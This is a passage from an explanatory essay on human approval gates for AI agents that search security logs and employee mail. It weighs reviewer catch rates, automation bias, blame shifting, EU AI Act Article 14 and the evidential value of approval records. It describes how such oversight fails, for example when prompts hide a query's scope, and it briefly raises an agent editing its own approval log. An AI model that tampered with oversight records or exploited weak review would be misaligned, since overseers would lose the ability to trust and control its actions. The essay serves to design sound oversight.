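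The survey does not establish that conclusion, since companies may also use prompts because they are easy to build or pass responsibility to the customer. The zero is also doubtful. A month before the survey's cut-off, Anthropic had described Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which makes this kind of check.

Wang, Li and Tian also cite a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. This weakens the claim that only people can judge intent, because a model that can predict most decisions is another source of information about what users want. But as with the 97% approval rate discussed earlier, agreeing with users' decisions doesn't show that a model can identify bad actions.

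The argument also fits security work less well than coding. A developer usually approves actions for a task they requested themselves. In a security team, an alert can start an agent without any request, and the approver may be an analyst who has just come on shift. That analyst may know less about the purpose of the agent's action than is written in the case notes. The analyst also does not have the final say on what the employer may look at.

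A person should set the purpose and limits of an investigation and be available for questions, but that doesn't mean a person should approve every query.

### Who may authorise a search of a colleague's mail?

Company rules or local law may require a named person to authorise a search of an employee's mail. An automatic reviewer can't fill that role, however few errors it makes, because nobody can question it at a hearing or hold it responsible for abusing its position. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) criticises how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems, but she agrees that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way.

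The catch rate matters less when approval is meant to authorise a search than when it is meant to find errors. A manager can have the right to authorise a search of Dana's mail without being able to read KQL, but they have to know what they are agreeing to. If the approval prompt mentions only Dana and the query covers 2,000 people, the manager hasn't meaningfully authorised the search of the other 1,999.

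The authoriser must also be free to refuse and have no stake in the result. If Dana is preparing a complaint against her manager, that manager shouldn't decide whether the agent may see whom she writes to. A privacy officer could give the once-per-investigation approval instead.

### When is a pause useful?

Pausing for approval lets the analyst redirect an agent even when its proposal is harmless. For instance, the agent may propose starting with Dana's sent mail, while the analyst knows that recent intruders have begun by creating forwarding rules. The analyst can tell the agent to check for forwarding rules first.

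Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. This suggests that people redirect an agent when they have a real choice, though many of the prompts are routine. A pause for approval probably helps more at the start of an investigation, or when a result changes its direction, than before a repeat search of the same sign-in table.

### Approval as an excuse for wider access

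A nominal check can make a risky system look acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause.

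Workload is part of the problem. Green points out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as reported in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

The same thing could happen with log searches. Suppose a firm would let an agent read 20 finance mailboxes without review, but gives it all 2,000 because an analyst has to approve each query. Assume the number of mailboxes the agent wrongly tries to search grows in proportion to the number it can reach.

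| Share of bad searches that reviewers block | Wrongly searched mailboxes, compared with 20-mailbox access and no review |
|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in the coding study | 86 times as many |
| 54%, as when analysts saw wrongly cleared emails | 46 times as many |
| 99% | The same number |

The firm's reviewers would need to catch 99% of bad proposals to keep the increase in access from making things worse. The proportions are invented, but any large increase in access would leave the firm worse off unless its reviewers were nearly perfect.

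A weak check is better than none if the agent's access stays the same, but Green argues that the check changes how much access people are willing to give.

Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, rather than simply abandon oversight. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

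A private security team can't hold a public vote, but it can follow these steps in the same order. The team would first set the agent's permissions as if nobody would read the approval prompts. It could widen them later if its analysts caught the relevant kind of bad query in planted tests and someone outside the team, such as the privacy officer, agreed. Approval would then add protection, but it wouldn't be the reason for the access.

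### Blame for an error the analyst couldn't see

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and they wrongly inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators made mistakes, but the plant's designers had given them wrong information and its managers had ignored earlier faults.

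An analyst who approves a query through Elastic's custom-tool prompt could be in a similar position, because the prompt leaves out the parameters. The log would record that the analyst allowed a search of everybody's mail, even though the prompt didn't show how broad the search was.

Under the certification rules Elish describes, an aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover fails, only the pilot can be blamed. A company could judge an approval gate the same way and blame the analyst for an error because the software paused, displayed a prompt and recorded a click.

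Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press reports blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her cases show that unfair blame can happen, but not how often.

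Removing the approval gate wouldn't stop managers from blaming whoever was on duty. A detailed record of each approval could protect the analyst by showing that the prompt hid the time window, or that it was the 180th of the shift. The company should also decide in advance that the manager who sets the agent's access and the number of prompts is responsible for both, and that the analyst is responsible only for what they could check with the information in the prompt and the time they had.

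### What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

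- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

None of this requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 comes close for some biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

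The AI Act asks providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a security team, the provider might add a warning to each approval prompt, while the employer decides that one analyst must answer 200 of them. A separate article of the Act does require the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

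Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A signed training form would be easy to check but would show little about whether the analyst notices a bad query.

**Would the Act cover an agent that searches logs?** Probably not, if the agent only investigates intrusions. The high-risk class includes AI in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, two of which come close:

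- *Critical infrastructure.* The list covers safety components of services such as electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. But recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.
- *Employment.* The list covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool sold for scoring employees on how likely they are to leak data could fall under this heading.

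An agent's intended purpose therefore matters more than its ability to search logs. If Dana's firm bought an agent to investigate stolen accounts and then used it to measure how long she works each day, the agent could become high-risk under the Act, and the firm could take on the provider's duties. This is a reading of the Act's text, and regulators or courts may interpret it differently.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. If the Act covers log-search software, the first date would normally apply. Data protection law applies to Dana's mail in any case.

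### What can an approval record prove?

Suppose Dana complains six months later that the security team read her mail. A query log can show what the agent searched, but an approval record can also show which analyst approved the search and what purpose the proposal stated before anyone saw the results. That makes it harder for the company to invent a justification afterwards.

The record also has to identify the approver reliably. In Elastic's example, the workflow can post a Slack message with "Approved by" followed by the reviewer's free-text notes. The reviewer could type "looks fine" or a colleague's name. The software should take the name from the reviewer's sign-in instead.

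Even a complete record has limits:

| What the record can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|
| Which account approved the query, and when | That the account's owner was at the keyboard |
| The exact text approved, and whether the same text ran | That the analyst understood it |
| Everything the prompt displayed | That the analyst noticed the important part |
| How long the prompt was open | That the analyst spent the time reading |
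| The results of the query | That the analyst could have predicted them |

A very short decision time can be strong evidence of carelessness, because nobody checks a ten-line query in one second. But if a prompt stayed open for three minutes, the analyst may only have been answering the phone.

The record is also worth little if the agent can edit it. Software outside the agent's control should write the entries, and neither the agent nor the approver should be able to change them.

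The short written answer suggested earlier is better evidence of understanding if the analyst writes it after reading the query. If the analyst writes "Dana's mail for one week" about a query that covers everyone for ninety days, the record contains direct evidence of a misunderstanding, and the software can stop the query. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because the analyst may have copied it from the proposal.
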